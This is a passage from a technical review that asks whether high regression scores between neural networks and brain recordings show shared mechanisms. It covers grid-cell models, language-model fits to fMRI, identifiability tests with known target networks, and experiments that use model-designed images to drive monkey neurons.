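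Whether a network developed grids depended most on its output code. Grids did not develop when the outputs were plain coordinates, or units with a single bump of activity around their preferred spot. They appeared reliably only with a code called difference of softmaxes, roughly a narrow bump minus a wider one, which pushes an output unit below its baseline in a ring around its spot. The earlier papers described a similar code, a difference of Gaussians, but their software used the softmax version. In a dense sweep of the Gaussian version, one of 1,086 runs had better grid scores than the softmax networks, and two runs that differed from it only in their random starting point failed to repeat the result. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the output units varied widths and several active spots each, as real place cells have, the networks tracked position equally well but the grids disappeared.

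The shape of the output explains much of this. One can write the profile of an output unit as a sum of waves. In one dimension, the strength of the wave with frequency k is proportional to

αₑσₑ exp(−σₑ²k²/2) − αᵢσᵢ exp(−σᵢ²k²/2)

where αₑ and σₑ are the height and width of the narrow bump, and αᵢ and σᵢ those of the wide one. For a single bump of height 1 and width 1, the strength is greatest at k = 0, a pattern that does not vary across space. Subtracting a bump half as high and twice as wide brings the strength at k = 0 down to zero and creates a peak of about 0.47 near k = 0.96. The strongest pattern then repeats every 2π/0.96, or about 6.5 times the width of the narrow bump. In a simplified theory of training, hidden units take on the strongest pattern in their targets, so the researcher's choice of bump sets the spacing of the grid. The sweep agreed with this: wider bumps gave wider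 grids. Almost every network also developed a single spacing, where a real animal has several.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), several of whom had also worked on the 2021 regressions, give the other side's account of when grids appear in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*. They say hexagonal grids appear when the hidden activations cannot be negative and the place-cell outputs have a suppressed surround. Their networks learned square lattices when the outputs were broad and had no surround, and irregular patterns when the outputs had a surround but activations could be negative. They found the same in three architectures, and they consider the two conditions simple and biologically plausible.

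So both sides agree that the output code matters. One of the three architectures, a feedforward network, further supports the critics. It receives place-cell activity and never tracks movement, yet it develops hexagons under the same two conditions, so path integration cannot be producing the hexagons in these models.

The two sides still disagree about how precisely the conditions must be set for grids to appear. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, describe a separate reply from Sorscher's group, arguing that the theory already covered the critics' results and that grids survive changes to the width of the bump. By the critics' account, Sorscher's group varied the width only from 11 to 13 centimetres. The critics varied it from 8 to 20 centimetres, in networks as large as those in the reply, and found the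 grids highly sensitive to it. They also trained networks on plain bumps between 5 and 50 centimetres wide and found no more lattice structure than in smoothed random noise.

### Effective dimensionality

According to the critics, networks of the kind Nayebi and colleagues used have few grid cells, one grid spacing instead of several, and outputs unlike real place cells. Yet in the regressions, they predicted the mouse's cells about as well as other mice's cells did.

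Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that the networks score well because their activations vary in many different ways, which gives the regression more to work with. They measured this by effective dimensionality. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the activations along their principal components, the effective dimensionality is

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Four components with a variance of 1 each give 4²/4 = 4. If the variances are 7, 1, 1 and 1, the result is 10²/52, or about 1.9, because one component has most of the variance.

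The regression can only add up weighted copies of the maps it receives, so its fit depends on which maps the network provides. Suppose a network had two units, one whose activation rises from west to east and one whose activation rises from south to north. Any weighted sum of their maps is a tilted plane, which cannot match a cell that fires in the middle of the floor. If the network instead had a hundred units, each most active around a different spot, a weighted sum of their maps could approximate almost any smooth map, regardless of how the real cell produces it.

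To test the idea, Schaeffer and colleagues retrained Nayebi's five architectures and compared their effective dimensionality with the published scores. The scores rose roughly with the logarithm of effective dimensionality. They cautioned that this was not yet strong evidence, and they could not rerun the regressions because the analysis code was not public. They also predicted that the same relation would appear elsewhere, and two independent groups then reported it, one for macaque IT and one for human hearing.

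Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2024) generalise from this case in *Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About the Brain?* The models that best fitted entorhinal cortex were inconsistent with key properties of the circuit, so the score was a poor guide to how the circuit works. They call this an instance of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less useful once people optimise it. In their view, researchers who select networks by linear predictivity mostly rediscover the properties of linear regression.

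That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. Dimensionality and score would also be correlated if the brain's activity were high-dimensional and the richer networks captured more of it. Nayebi and colleagues also included a control that used every component of the simulated place cells, which explained only about half of the explainable variance. This result does not refute the conjecture, because a model can have many components and still have low effective dimensionality. A better test would compare networks of equal effective dimensionality, some trained to track position and some not.

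### A different way of tracking position

Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, review the dispute and agree fully with neither side. They do not think the need for particular settings is fatal, since the brain could have those settings, but they worry more that nobody has observed place cells with the required surround. They also find a role for path integration. Models that only encode position efficiently can produce hexagonal lattices, but these fall into two groups rotated by 30 degrees from each other, which real modules do not show. Adding path integration aligns the lattices. Several spacings emerge only when the training objective also rewards codes that a nonlinear decoder can read. Schaeffer's own group later trained networks that meet these conditions and obtained several modules without any place-cell targets.

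Dorrell and Whittington's most important conclusion for the regression scores is that the brain and standard trained recurrent networks seem to update position using fundamentally different mechanisms. In the brain, some cells respond to a grid position and a direction of movement together. In the leading theory, these cells push activity from one grid cell to the next as the animal moves, and estimates of the connections between real cells match the pattern this requires. Researchers who examined the recurrent networks found units with striped rate maps, each tracking movement along one direction, and the networks could still path integrate without their grid units.

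Those studies did not test Nayebi's gated network, the model with the near-perfect score, so their conclusion may not apply to it. But Nayebi's own interventions suggest the same conclusion. The team deleted every unit with a grid score above 0.3, between 21 and 24 percent of the layer, and the network's performance fell by a few percent at most. Under stricter definitions of a grid unit, deleting the grid units lowered performance about as much as deleting the same number of other units.

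Grid cells may matter more to the animal. Dorrell and Whittington cite an experiment in which removing a receptor from this part of the mouse brain disrupted grid cells, spared other spatial cells and impaired path integration. They call the behavioural evidence specific and strong. Sorscher and colleagues cite the same experiment but think there is little direct evidence, because grid cells are so hard to separate from the rest of the region.

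If dimensionality explains the fit, that only removes a reason to believe in a shared mechanism. The striped units in the entorhinal case are evidence that the mechanisms actually differ. Researchers found these units by examining and altering the networks.

### Language models and people reading

*The neural architecture of language* (2021), by Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. According to *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), by Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, the best was GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to predict the next word. On one data set it accounted for 100 percent of the explainable variance. Schrimpf's team took this as evidence that the brain may also be optimised to predict the next word. Models with random weights also did surprisingly well, which led to speculation that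 the transformer architecture itself makes a network more brain-like.

The data set with the perfect score comes from two experiments in which people read short passages in a brain scanner, which recorded one image after each sentence. One experiment had nine participants and 384 sentences, and the other had six participants and 243 sentences. These scans change slowly, so images taken a few seconds apart resemble each other whatever the person is reading. The 2021 analysis assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so the training set usually included neighbours of a test sentence from the same passage. A regression could therefore do well using only information about which passage a sentence came from.

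Feghhi and colleagues built a model that encodes only which passage a sentence belongs to and which sentences are near it. It represents each sentence by a list of numbers, with one entry for every sentence in the experiment. The entry for the sentence itself is largest, the entries for its neighbours in the passage are smaller, and the entries for sentences in other passages are zero. The model has no information about the words in the sentences, yet with random splits it predicted the scans better than GPT2-XL in both experiments. It accounted for 81.5 percent of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the first experiment and 62.7 percent in the second.

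Keeping whole passages together, so that no passage contributed to both training and test, reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers. The early and late layers had scored best with random splits, but now the middle layers did. Across layers, the two sets of scores correlated at −0.93 in the first experiment and −0.76 in the second. Anyone who had used the random-split scores to decide which layers most resemble the brain would have picked the wrong ones.

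Since a model without words can score higher than GPT2-XL, the original score is little evidence for a shared mechanism and no evidence against one.

The entorhinal regressions may have a milder form of the same problem. Nayebi and colleagues trained on a random 20 percent of the bins, so about five in six of the held-out bins away from the walls touch at least one training bin. Because rate maps are smooth, this could raise all the scores, though it can't explain why some networks beat others on the same bins. The tests in a new arena don't remove the concern if they split the bins in the same way.

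### What simple features recover

With whole passages held out, GPT2-XL still predicted something, though not much: its R² was 0.032 in the first experiment and 0.037 in the second, before any correction for noise. Feghhi and colleagues asked how much of this simpler features could explain. Their measure is

1 − (R² of both together − R² of the simple features) / R² of GPT2-XL

If the simple features score 0.03, GPT2-XL scores 0.04 and the two together score 0.05, then GPT2-XL adds 0.02 and the simple features account for half of its score. They added features in order of complexity, with these results:

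| Features in the simple model | First experiment (%) | Second experiment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39.1 | 60.7 |
| + a fixed vector for each content word | 81.2 | 90.1 |
| + a vector for the word's sense in context | 86.2 | 92.5 |
| + a representation of sentence structure | 89.9 | 97.8 |

For the untrained model, sentence length and position alone accounted for 98.4 percent of the score in the first experiment and all of it in the second. The network encodes both even with random weights. Its activation function gives outputs that are positive on average, so summing the activations over all the words gives a larger total for a longer sentence. The network also adds a distinct vector for each position in the text, so sentences in the same position have similar activations. These effects don't suggest that the architecture processes language as people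 do.

The trained model's result is less damaging, because a fixed vector for each word carries a good deal of meaning, and people who read a sentence presumably represent the meanings of its words. The scores fit the view that GPT2-XL and the brain both respond to word meaning, but give little support to the stronger claim that both combine words in context in the same way.

The results were no better in the other two data sets. In recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface, made while people read single sentences, a word's position in its sentence accounted for 81.6 percent of GPT2-XL's score. In scans of people listening to stories, GPT2-XL did no better than chance when whole stories were held out for testing. However, position may predict the electrode signal well because it tracks a real language process. Earlier work on the same data suggested that the signal builds up over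 a sentence because the reader is assembling its meaning. Feghhi and colleagues also point out that all three data sets are small, and that complex features might add much more in data sets with many hours of recordings per person.

Some of the original authors have since moved towards a similar view. Blank, the second author of the 2021 paper, was also a senior author of the reanalysis. Three others, Kauf, Tuckute and Fedorenko, reported with colleagues in 2024 that word meaning, not syntax, contributes most to the similarity between models and brains. But that study also used random splits. So did a 2024 paper from Schrimpf's group, which found that models trained on only as much text as a child might encounter made good predictions.

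Tuckute and colleagues offered a better defence in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (2024). They used a model to find sentences that raise or lower activity in the brain's language areas, which a regression that had only learned which scans were adjacent could not do. This success shows that the model captures something about which sentences excite these areas, but not whether it processes sentences in a similar way to the brain.

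Later work with other recordings has also found real predictions that are hard to interpret. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) uses brain recordings from people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. Language models predicted activity in a wide network of brain areas in all three languages. But the layers that predicted best were not those expected from surprisal, which measures how unpredictable each word is. This counts against next-word prediction as the main reason for the fit. Intrinsic dimensionality, which is related to the measure used for grid cells, did not explain the pattern across layers either, so the explanation proposed for entorhinal cortex may not apply to language.

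### A stricter test with weak scores

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, set out to test whether prediction scores are enough. The study used three sets of recordings made during natural language and six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. To pass, a model had to meet four requirements:

1. It predicts held-out recordings better than basic features of the stimulus and better than the best of several severe controls, such as the model's own features shifted in time or random features with the same number of dimensions.
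2. Its pattern of similarity to different recording sites resembles the pattern between brains.
3. Removing one kind of information from its features, such as surprisal, harms the predictions that should depend on it more than others.
4. Its scores are high enough relative to the agreement between repeated brain recordings.

No model met any of these requirements. In 196 of 414 comparisons of predictive scores, the model beat the basic features, but it never also beat the best severe control. Removing information made the predictions worse in 2,710 of 4,320 tests, but Jia counted none of these as evidence of a mechanism because the model had not passed the earlier requirements. In the final table, the controls explained all 146 combined results.

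To check that the requirements could be met, Jia ran an artificial signal through the procedure, and it met all four. Jia also used one recording session of real brain data in place of the model and tested whether it matched another session. It met the second and fourth requirements on all nine measures in one data set and on none in another.

The study is a weak test of its own question because the models barely predicted the recordings. Only 35 of the 414 comparisons had a positive raw correlation. When all scores are close to zero, the best of several controls will often beat the model by chance. Jia also acknowledges that severe controls can absorb some genuine language-related variance, that 134 of the 146 combined results come from one data set, and that larger models might pass. The result shows that these models failed on these recordings, but it is much weaker evidence about whether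 a near-perfect score would have survived the same controls.

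## Tests in which the target network is known

Researchers can measure how often regression gives the wrong model the highest score by replacing the brain with an artificial network whose design they know. They treat its activations as recordings, fit several candidate networks to them, and check whether the right candidate scores highest. The brain studies cannot measure this, because nobody knows which model of the brain is right.

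Han and colleagues had found that very different architectures predict the visual cortex almost equally well. They used this test to decide whether the architectures are equally good models of the cortex or the method cannot tell them apart.

### Six networks in place of the brain

The test used six architectures, all trained on ImageNet. AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 are convolutional, and ResNet18 also has connections that skip layers. CORnet-S is recurrent. ViT-B/32 is a transformer, which relies on attention. MLP-Mixer-B/16 alternates between mixing information across image patches and mixing features within each patch, without convolution or attention.

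Han and colleagues used each of the six networks in turn as the target, with all six as candidates. The matching candidate had the target's architecture but had started training from different random weights, except for the Mixer, where target and candidate were the same trained network. The researchers showed the networks 3,200 of the pasted-object pictures that Brain-Score uses, and sampled 3,000 units from each target layer to imitate electrodes, which record only some of the neurons in a brain area. They scored the candidates much as Brain-Score does, but with ridge regression.

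The right candidate scored highest for most target layers, but in many of those layers its lead was not statistically significant. For several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, a network with the wrong architecture had the higher median score. Some ResNet18 layers matched CORnet-S best, so a researcher who trusted the scores would have concluded that ResNet18, which has no recurrence, was recurrent. Neuroscientists have used regression scores to argue for recurrence in the visual cortex, so they could plausibly make this mistake.

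Han and colleagues also tried centered kernel alignment (CKA), which involves no fitting. For two tables of activations X and Y, with a row for each picture and the means subtracted,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if one set of activations is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other. Stretching a single direction lowers it, whereas regression can undo the stretch.

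The right candidate had the highest CKA score for every target, though some wrong candidates scored nearly as high. The margins grew when the calculation included every unit of the target layer. In a 2022 version of the study, Han and colleagues sampled only 1 percent of the units, and a wrong network then scored highest for some layers. Real recordings are sparser still, with electrode coverage equivalent to between 1 and 200 units per layer by their estimate.

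Measures without fitted weights aren't always more reliable. In *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated responses from 20 features and tested whether each method scored the true features higher than a rival set with some of them replaced. Regression and representational similarity analysis each did better under some conditions, depending on how the features produced the responses and how the researchers measured distance. In simulated brain scans, fitting weights to the features improved the match for both true and rival models but didn't consistently make the choice between them more accurate.

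### The choice of pictures

To compare sets of pictures, Han and colleagues defined an identifiability index:

index = (score of the right candidate − mean score of the wrong ones) / (score of the right candidate + mean score of the wrong ones)

If the right candidate scores 0.8 and the others average 0.6, the index is 0.2/1.4, or about 0.14. An index of zero means that the right candidate scores the same as the average wrong one. The index can be positive even when a wrong candidate scores highest, if the other wrong candidates score low enough. For example, if the right candidate scores 0.8 and the wrong ones score 0.85, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the wrong candidates' mean is 0.57 and the index is about 0.17.

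The index was lowest for images of texture and noise, and higher for pasted objects, ImageNet photographs and photographs collected from the web. Brain-Score used texture and noise to compare models of V1 and V2, yet even the early layers of the targets were poorly identified with these images. There were only 135 of them, against at least 3,000 in each of the other sets, which may account for part of the difference. The index was as high for the web photographs as for the ImageNet ones, and often higher, although the networks had been trained on ImageNet. The index also rose with depth, so later layers were easier to identify.

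### Identifying a type of architecture

A laboratory will never have an exact copy of the brain among its candidate models, but it might hope to learn whether the brain does something like convolution or attention. Han and colleagues therefore removed the target's exact architecture from the candidates and compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers on three targets: VGG13, ResNet34 and the transformer ViT-L/16.

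The average scores of the two types did not differ significantly in 10 of the 54 target layers with regression, or in 15 with CKA. Scores also varied a lot within each type. Even where the averages differed, the type that scored higher could depend on which networks the researchers included.

These errors occurred in unusually favourable conditions. The targets responded identically each time they processed a picture, and in the first test the true architecture was always a candidate. Han and colleagues accept that one could read the results optimistically, since both methods usually found the right network. But AlexNet predicted the real macaque recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet, or slightly better. They think this suggests that prediction scores may already reveal nearly as much about architecture as they can. Part of the reason may be that the activation function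 introduces distortion between copies of a network, as in the tests by Thobani and colleagues.

### The same test with realistic noise

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, added noise and used human choices instead of neural recordings. In their data, people had seen three photographs at a time and picked the odd one out. A vision model can do the same task by comparing its activations for each pair of photographs. The photograph outside the most similar pair is the most likely choice. To match people's choices better, the researchers fitted a matrix that linearly transforms the activations before the comparison.

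They fitted 20 models to 4.5 million human judgments in this way. With the full matrix, several models predicted people's judgments almost as well as the noise allowed, and none was significantly better than all the rest. They then used each model to generate artificial choices, with as much randomness as people show, and refitted all 20 models to these choices from scratch. They counted a run as a success if the model that had generated the choices also predicted them best.

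Guessing would succeed in 5 percent of runs. The success rate was below 20 percent with a few thousand artificial choices and below 50 percent with 100,000, and it levelled off below 80 percent even with 4.2 million. The errors were systematic, and the test often picked a version of CLIP when another model had produced the data. Reducing every model to 500 principal components, so that all had the same number of weights to fit, did not help. In a larger set of 30 models, the easier task of identifying the type of architecture, convolutional or transformer, succeeded in 70.3 percent of runs.

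Restricting the matrix made the true model easier to identify but made every model worse at predicting people's choices. Models were harder to identify when fitting them to human data had greatly changed their similarities or left their activations with a high effective dimensionality. Avitan and Golan warn that the numbers may not apply to neural recordings, which provide many continuous responses per picture instead of one choice. Still, even with a very large data set, the best-fitting model was not reliably the true one.

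### Three small networks

Confusing one architecture with another might not matter much if a good fit at least showed that two networks compute the same thing. It doesn't show that either. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1, and three networks:

- A has one hidden unit, x₁, and outputs x₁.
- B has two hidden units, x₁ and 5x₂, and outputs x₁.
- C has the same hidden units as B and outputs x₂.

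| Comparison | Same output? | R² for the hidden units | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | No | 1 in both directions | 1 |
| A and B | Yes | B predicts A: 1. A predicts B: 1 for the first unit, 0 for the second | 0.04 |

B and C predict each other perfectly although their outputs are unrelated. A and B always give the same output, but A cannot predict B's second unit, because nothing in A varies with x₂. CKA is no better than regression here, since it gives B and C a perfect score and A and B a score of almost zero.

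A probe for x₂ would also score perfectly on both B and C, but only C uses x₂. Setting the second hidden unit to zero would reveal this difference, because it would make C's output zero and leave B's unchanged.

Stitching the networks together would not reveal it. In stitching, researchers feed one network's hidden activations through a fitted map into the later layers of another and check whether the combination still performs the second network's task. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that two sets of activations hold the same information about a task only if stitching works in both directions. It does for A and B when the task is to output x₁. But B's hidden units also work perfectly when stitched into C's output layer, because they include x₂. The paper calls two representations functionally similar if they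 make the same information about a task usable. This definition concerns what later layers could do with the activations, so B and C meet it for every task, although their outputs differ.

### The general case

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far hidden activations can vary without any change in what a network does. They studied networks with two layers of weights and no activation function, so that an input x produces the output W₂W₁x. The hidden activations are h = W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q,

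(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁

One can therefore insert Q after the first layer and undo it in the second, which changes the hidden activations from h to Qh but keeps the output the same for every input. In one demonstration, researchers chose weights that solved a classification task exactly while making the table of hidden activations form a picture of an elephant.

If two networks differ only by Q, linear regression can predict each one's activations perfectly from the other's, because it can fit Q or its inverse. Q does change CKA and representational similarity, unless it is just a rotation, a reflection or a uniform rescaling. Regression fails because the hidden layer can also carry parts of the input that the task doesn't need, as long as the output weights multiply them by zero or cancel them out. B's second unit is an example.

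Braun and colleagues call a solution task-specific if the training data fully determine how similar the hidden activations are for each pair of inputs. In a task-agnostic solution, those similarities also depend on which of the many possible weights the network has. Task-specific solutions come from adding a requirement, such as making the weights as small as possible while still solving the task. All solutions that meet the same requirement have the same hidden activations up to a rotation or reflection.

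To test which of these differences regression detects, they simulated networks with six inputs, 16 hidden units and two outputs. They varied the weights through a random walk among solutions of a given type and used ridge regression to predict one network's hidden activations from another's. Pairs that computed the same function had slightly higher R² on average, but the type of solution affected R² more. Task-agnostic sources gave the best predictions when the two networks computed different functions. When the functions were the same, predictions were worst from a task-specific network to a task-agnostic one.

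The number of directions in the hidden activations explains this. With two outputs, a task-specific solution needs at most two directions. A task-agnostic one can also keep the rest of the input, which gives the regression more directions to use, whatever the target computes. This supports the suspicion, raised about the grid-cell models, that high-dimensional activations can produce high scores without a shared mechanism. The simulation is a small illustration, with only four training inputs. Braun and colleagues report R² on the same inputs used for the fit, and four varied inputs are easy to fit. But the argument about directions would also hold for new inputs.

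The same freedom affects probes. When the researchers trained a linear decoder on the hidden layer and then let the weights drift, the decoder soon became less accurate, although the network's outputs stayed the same. So if a probe stops working after further training, that is poor evidence that the network has changed what it does.

### What noise rules out

Many solutions are possible, yet trained networks and brains often have activations that reflect the structure of the task. Braun and colleagues considered three pressures that might favour such solutions. Doing well on new data does not favour them, because task-agnostic solutions can do just as well. Robustness to noise favours them in one case, depending on where the noise enters.

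Noise of variance σ² in the inputs raises the expected error by

(σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖²

This depends only on the product of the two weight matrices, so inserting Q makes no difference. Robustness to input noise favours networks with a small overall response to the input, but some of these networks are task-agnostic.

Noise in the weights, suitably scaled, raises the expected error by an amount that grows with

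‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

Here X contains the training inputs, one per column. The sum now has a separate term for each layer, so minimising it favours small hidden activations and small output weights. Only task-specific solutions minimise this sum.

In a network with a single hidden unit, let the first weight be q and the second 1/q, so that the output equals the input for any q. For an input of 1, the sum q² + 1/q² is 2 when q is 1 and about 25 when q is 5. A large q magnifies noise in the second weight because it makes the hidden activation large, while a small q magnifies noise in the first weight because it makes the second weight large.

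Unused information can also make a network more sensitive to noise in its weights. If we add noise of variance 0.01 to every output weight of networks A and B, the mean squared error of A's output is 0.01. B's is 0.26, because its second output weight is no longer exactly zero and some of 5x₂ reaches the output. Noise in the inputs would affect A and B equally. The strength of real synapses fluctuates, so brains may be under pressure to avoid solutions like B. Braun and colleagues suggest this as one reason why different systems might arrive at similar activations.

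### Networks with an activation function

Nobody has a full description of the possible solutions for ordinary nonlinear networks. Braun and colleagues tested whether similar results hold in networks with 1,024 hidden units that classify handwritten digits. The units were rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their summed input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The researchers reshaped a trained network's activations on 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing any of its predicted labels on the training set.

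They also made changes that leave the network's behaviour intact by construction:

- multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number
- adding units with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero
- duplicating units and halving the outgoing weights of both copies
- changing input weights only in directions that never vary in the training images

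Without noise, all the altered networks classified test images as well as the originals. Input noise harmed only those with changes in the unused input directions. Noise in the weights harmed the other three kinds more than the originals. Of these three, networks with duplicated units were affected least, because noise partly averages out between the copies. These results agree with the linear theory, but the nonlinear tests did not include regressions between networks. The finding that the type of solution matters more than the function therefore comes from the linear tests.

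### Which solutions training finds

Braun and colleagues show what is possible for networks that solve a task, however their weights were produced. But researchers usually train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights in small steps after each batch of examples and can favour some solutions over others with the same error.

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, give an extreme example, again in networks without activation functions. The platonic representation hypothesis is that large models come to represent data in similar ways even when their architectures differ. In Ziyin and Chuang's setting, almost all of the best solutions have hidden activations that do not match between networks. But the discrete, noisy steps of SGD act roughly like a small penalty on the size of the gradient, which determines each step.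 Inserting an invertible matrix between layers, as Braun and colleagues do, changes this penalty but not the error. With a single hidden unit, the penalty is again smallest when the two weights are balanced. Among the solutions with the lowest error, those with the smallest penalty all have the same hidden activations up to rotation and scale, even in networks with different widths and depths.

Thobani and colleagues found an almost linear relation between the summed inputs of their trained copies. This is more realistic evidence of the same kind, because those networks had activation functions. So a randomly chosen solution like B may be a poor guide to the networks that neuroscientists compare.

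Ziyin and Chuang's result is fragile, however. According to their analysis, perfect alignment fails with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, and when the networks learn from data with different features or from transformed labels. They put the CKA of real models at around 0.2, whereas their theorem predicts 1. The proof also covers only the minimum of an approximate training objective, and does not establish that SGD always reaches it.

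Convergence would also make a good fit less informative about architecture. In Ziyin and Chuang's model, every hidden layer of one network matches every hidden layer of the other, however many layers each has. Regression between any two of these layers would fit perfectly, so it could not show which network was deeper. If training pushes real networks toward this kind of convergence, a good fit may be better evidence that two systems learned similar tasks from similar data than that they share an architecture.

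## Driving neurons in monkey cortex with equally predictive models

Networks that predict a neuron's responses to ordinary photographs equally well may predict different responses to pictures the animal has never seen. An experimenter can test these predictions by using a fitted model to design new pictures. The experimenter calculates how a slight change to each pixel would raise or lower the predicted response, adjusts all the pixels slightly to move the prediction toward a chosen level, and repeats until it reaches that level. A monkey then looks at the picture while electrodes record the neuron. This is a harder test than predicting responses to held-out photographs, because the new pictures change exactly the features that the model's prediction depends on.

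### Models that raise a neuron's firing

In 2019, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo showed that a predictive model can also be used to control neurons in V4, the area before IT. According to *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, which reuses their data, the recordings came from three macaques and included responses to 640 greyscale pictures of objects pasted onto natural scenes. They built a model of each recording site from AlexNet's activations and used it to make two kinds of image.

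The first kind of image was meant to drive one neuron beyond its usual range. MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test* reports that the neurons were on average about 40 percent more active for these images than for natural ones. The second kind was meant to excite one neuron while keeping its neighbours quiet, and for most of the neurons tested, the neighbours' activity rose only a little. The images did not resemble natural objects, and a model that had only learned regularities of ordinary pictures would probably have failed, so this model must have captured something real about what excites V4 neurons.

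The models were nearly 90 percent accurate at predicting responses to natural images, but only about 54 percent accurate for synthetic ones. DiCarlo's claim for the work was modest: "Whether you understand how the model works or not, it's already useful".

More recent work from DiCarlo's laboratory achieved finer control in IT. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, recorded responses to natural images on one day, fitted a model overnight, and tested altered versions of new photographs the next day. In one set of experiments, they tried to raise activity at only one of seven sites. Three sites targeted this way rose by an average of 5.4, 3.8 and 3.5 units, where one unit is roughly a site's standard deviation across natural images, while the other sites barely changed. In four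 further experiments, they targeted an arbitrary mixture of ten sites. The average shift in the intended direction was 2.7 units, about two and a half times the unintended shift.

The model predicted stronger and more precise effects than the team observed, but it mostly ranked the mixtures correctly by how easy they were to raise. Lowering activity generally worked less well than raising it, so they concentrated on increases.

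Controlling neurons does not always require a model of them. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, altered photographs of human faces so that face-selective neurons in two monkeys would respond as if to monkey faces. One method used a network fitted to 22 of these neurons. The network explained about 40 percent of the variance in their responses to held-out images. Another method used CycleGAN, a network that learns to translate one category of image into another without neural data. The researchers trained a classifier on the neurons' responses to unaltered faces and counted an alteration as successful if the classifier labelled the response to it "monkey". With the largest changes allowed, the best neuron-based method succeeded for 19 percent of the images and CycleGAN for 21 percent. So a successful manipulation may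 show only that the method changes the image features that affect the neurons. Yuan and colleagues also found that encoding models fitted on unaltered images failed to predict the neurons' responses to altered ones.

### Two networks that predict equally well

*Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two models with the same predictive score, which none of the experiments above did. Both models were versions of ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network. One had ordinary training, and the other had adversarial training, in which the network must still label images correctly after someone has slightly altered their pixels in whatever way would most mislead it. Researchers call a network trained this way robust.

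The team recorded from face-selective regions of IT in two macaques and fitted both networks to each site, using responses to 800 photographs. On held-out photographs, the two models had nearly the same R² at many sites. For the main test, the researchers chose the five most reliable sites in each monkey and proceeded as follows:

1. They took ten photographs as starting points, or seeds.
2. For each site and each network, they turned every seed into a series of 11 images, with predicted responses that rose in steps from below the seed's level to above it. The method, feature accentuation, changes the seed in the ways that most affect the model's prediction.
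3. They showed the images to the monkey the next day and recorded the sites again.
4. They correlated the intended responses with the recorded ones.

These are the mean correlations, with the standard deviation across the five sites in brackets:

| | Robust ResNet-50 | Standard ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.855 (0.055) | 0.470 (0.116) |
| Second monkey | 0.711 (0.123) | 0.308 (0.189) |

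Squaring the first monkey's figures gives a rough estimate that the intended steps account for about 73 percent of the variation in firing with the robust network and 22 percent with the standard one. The images from the robust network mainly changed the contours of faces, while those from the standard network mainly changed local texture such as hair and fur.

The researchers then made images on which the two models disagreed as much as possible, so that one predicted strong firing and the other predicted suppression. Only the robust model's predictions correlated positively with the recordings. In *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli*, co-author Wang (2025) reports that the neurons became less active when shown images for which the standard model predicted high firing and the robust model predicted low firing, and more active when the predictions were reversed. Wang concludes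 that the two models share the features that predict responses to natural images, and that the predictive features found only in the standard model are more often spurious.

This is strong evidence that models with equal scores can still differ in a real way, because both models used the same monkeys, sites and fitting photographs. It is weaker evidence about IT as a whole, because there were only ten sites, all in face-selective regions and chosen for their reliability. The score is also a correlation, which ignores scale, so it shows that the robust network raised and lowered firing in the intended order, but not whether the changes were the intended size. This matters because a model can overestimate its effects, as Gaziv and colleagues' model did.

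A larger comparison, summarised in the conference abstract *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (Wang, 2025), found the same pattern. The team recorded from V3, V4 or the front part of IT in five macaques and fitted ten networks, including versions of AlexNet, ResNet and vision transformers. All except AlexNet predicted responses to held-out photographs about equally well. Using ten seeds and 11 levels again, the team found that the adversarially trained networks, now including a transformer, controlled the neurons most consistently. For some sites the correlation exceeded 0.8. Both a convolutional network and a transformer did well after adversarial training, which suggests that the training method matters more than the architecture.

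### Are small image changes enough?

A less demanding test would skip the second recording session and measure only how easily each model's predictions change. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) tried this with 14 ordinary networks and several robust ones, fitted to human brain scans from areas that respond to faces, bodies or scenes. The ordinary networks predicted responses to held-out images about equally well. They then searched for changes to each image, too small for people to notice, that would shift the predicted response as far as possible. In one example, such a change moved the face area's predicted response to a face from high to well outside the expected range. The same noise had almost no effect when shuffled.

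The models differed much more in this sensitivity than in predictive accuracy, and the robust networks were the most stable. Changes designed for one ordinary network often had little effect on another. If all these models had found the features the brain responds to, changes designed for one should have affected the others more often.

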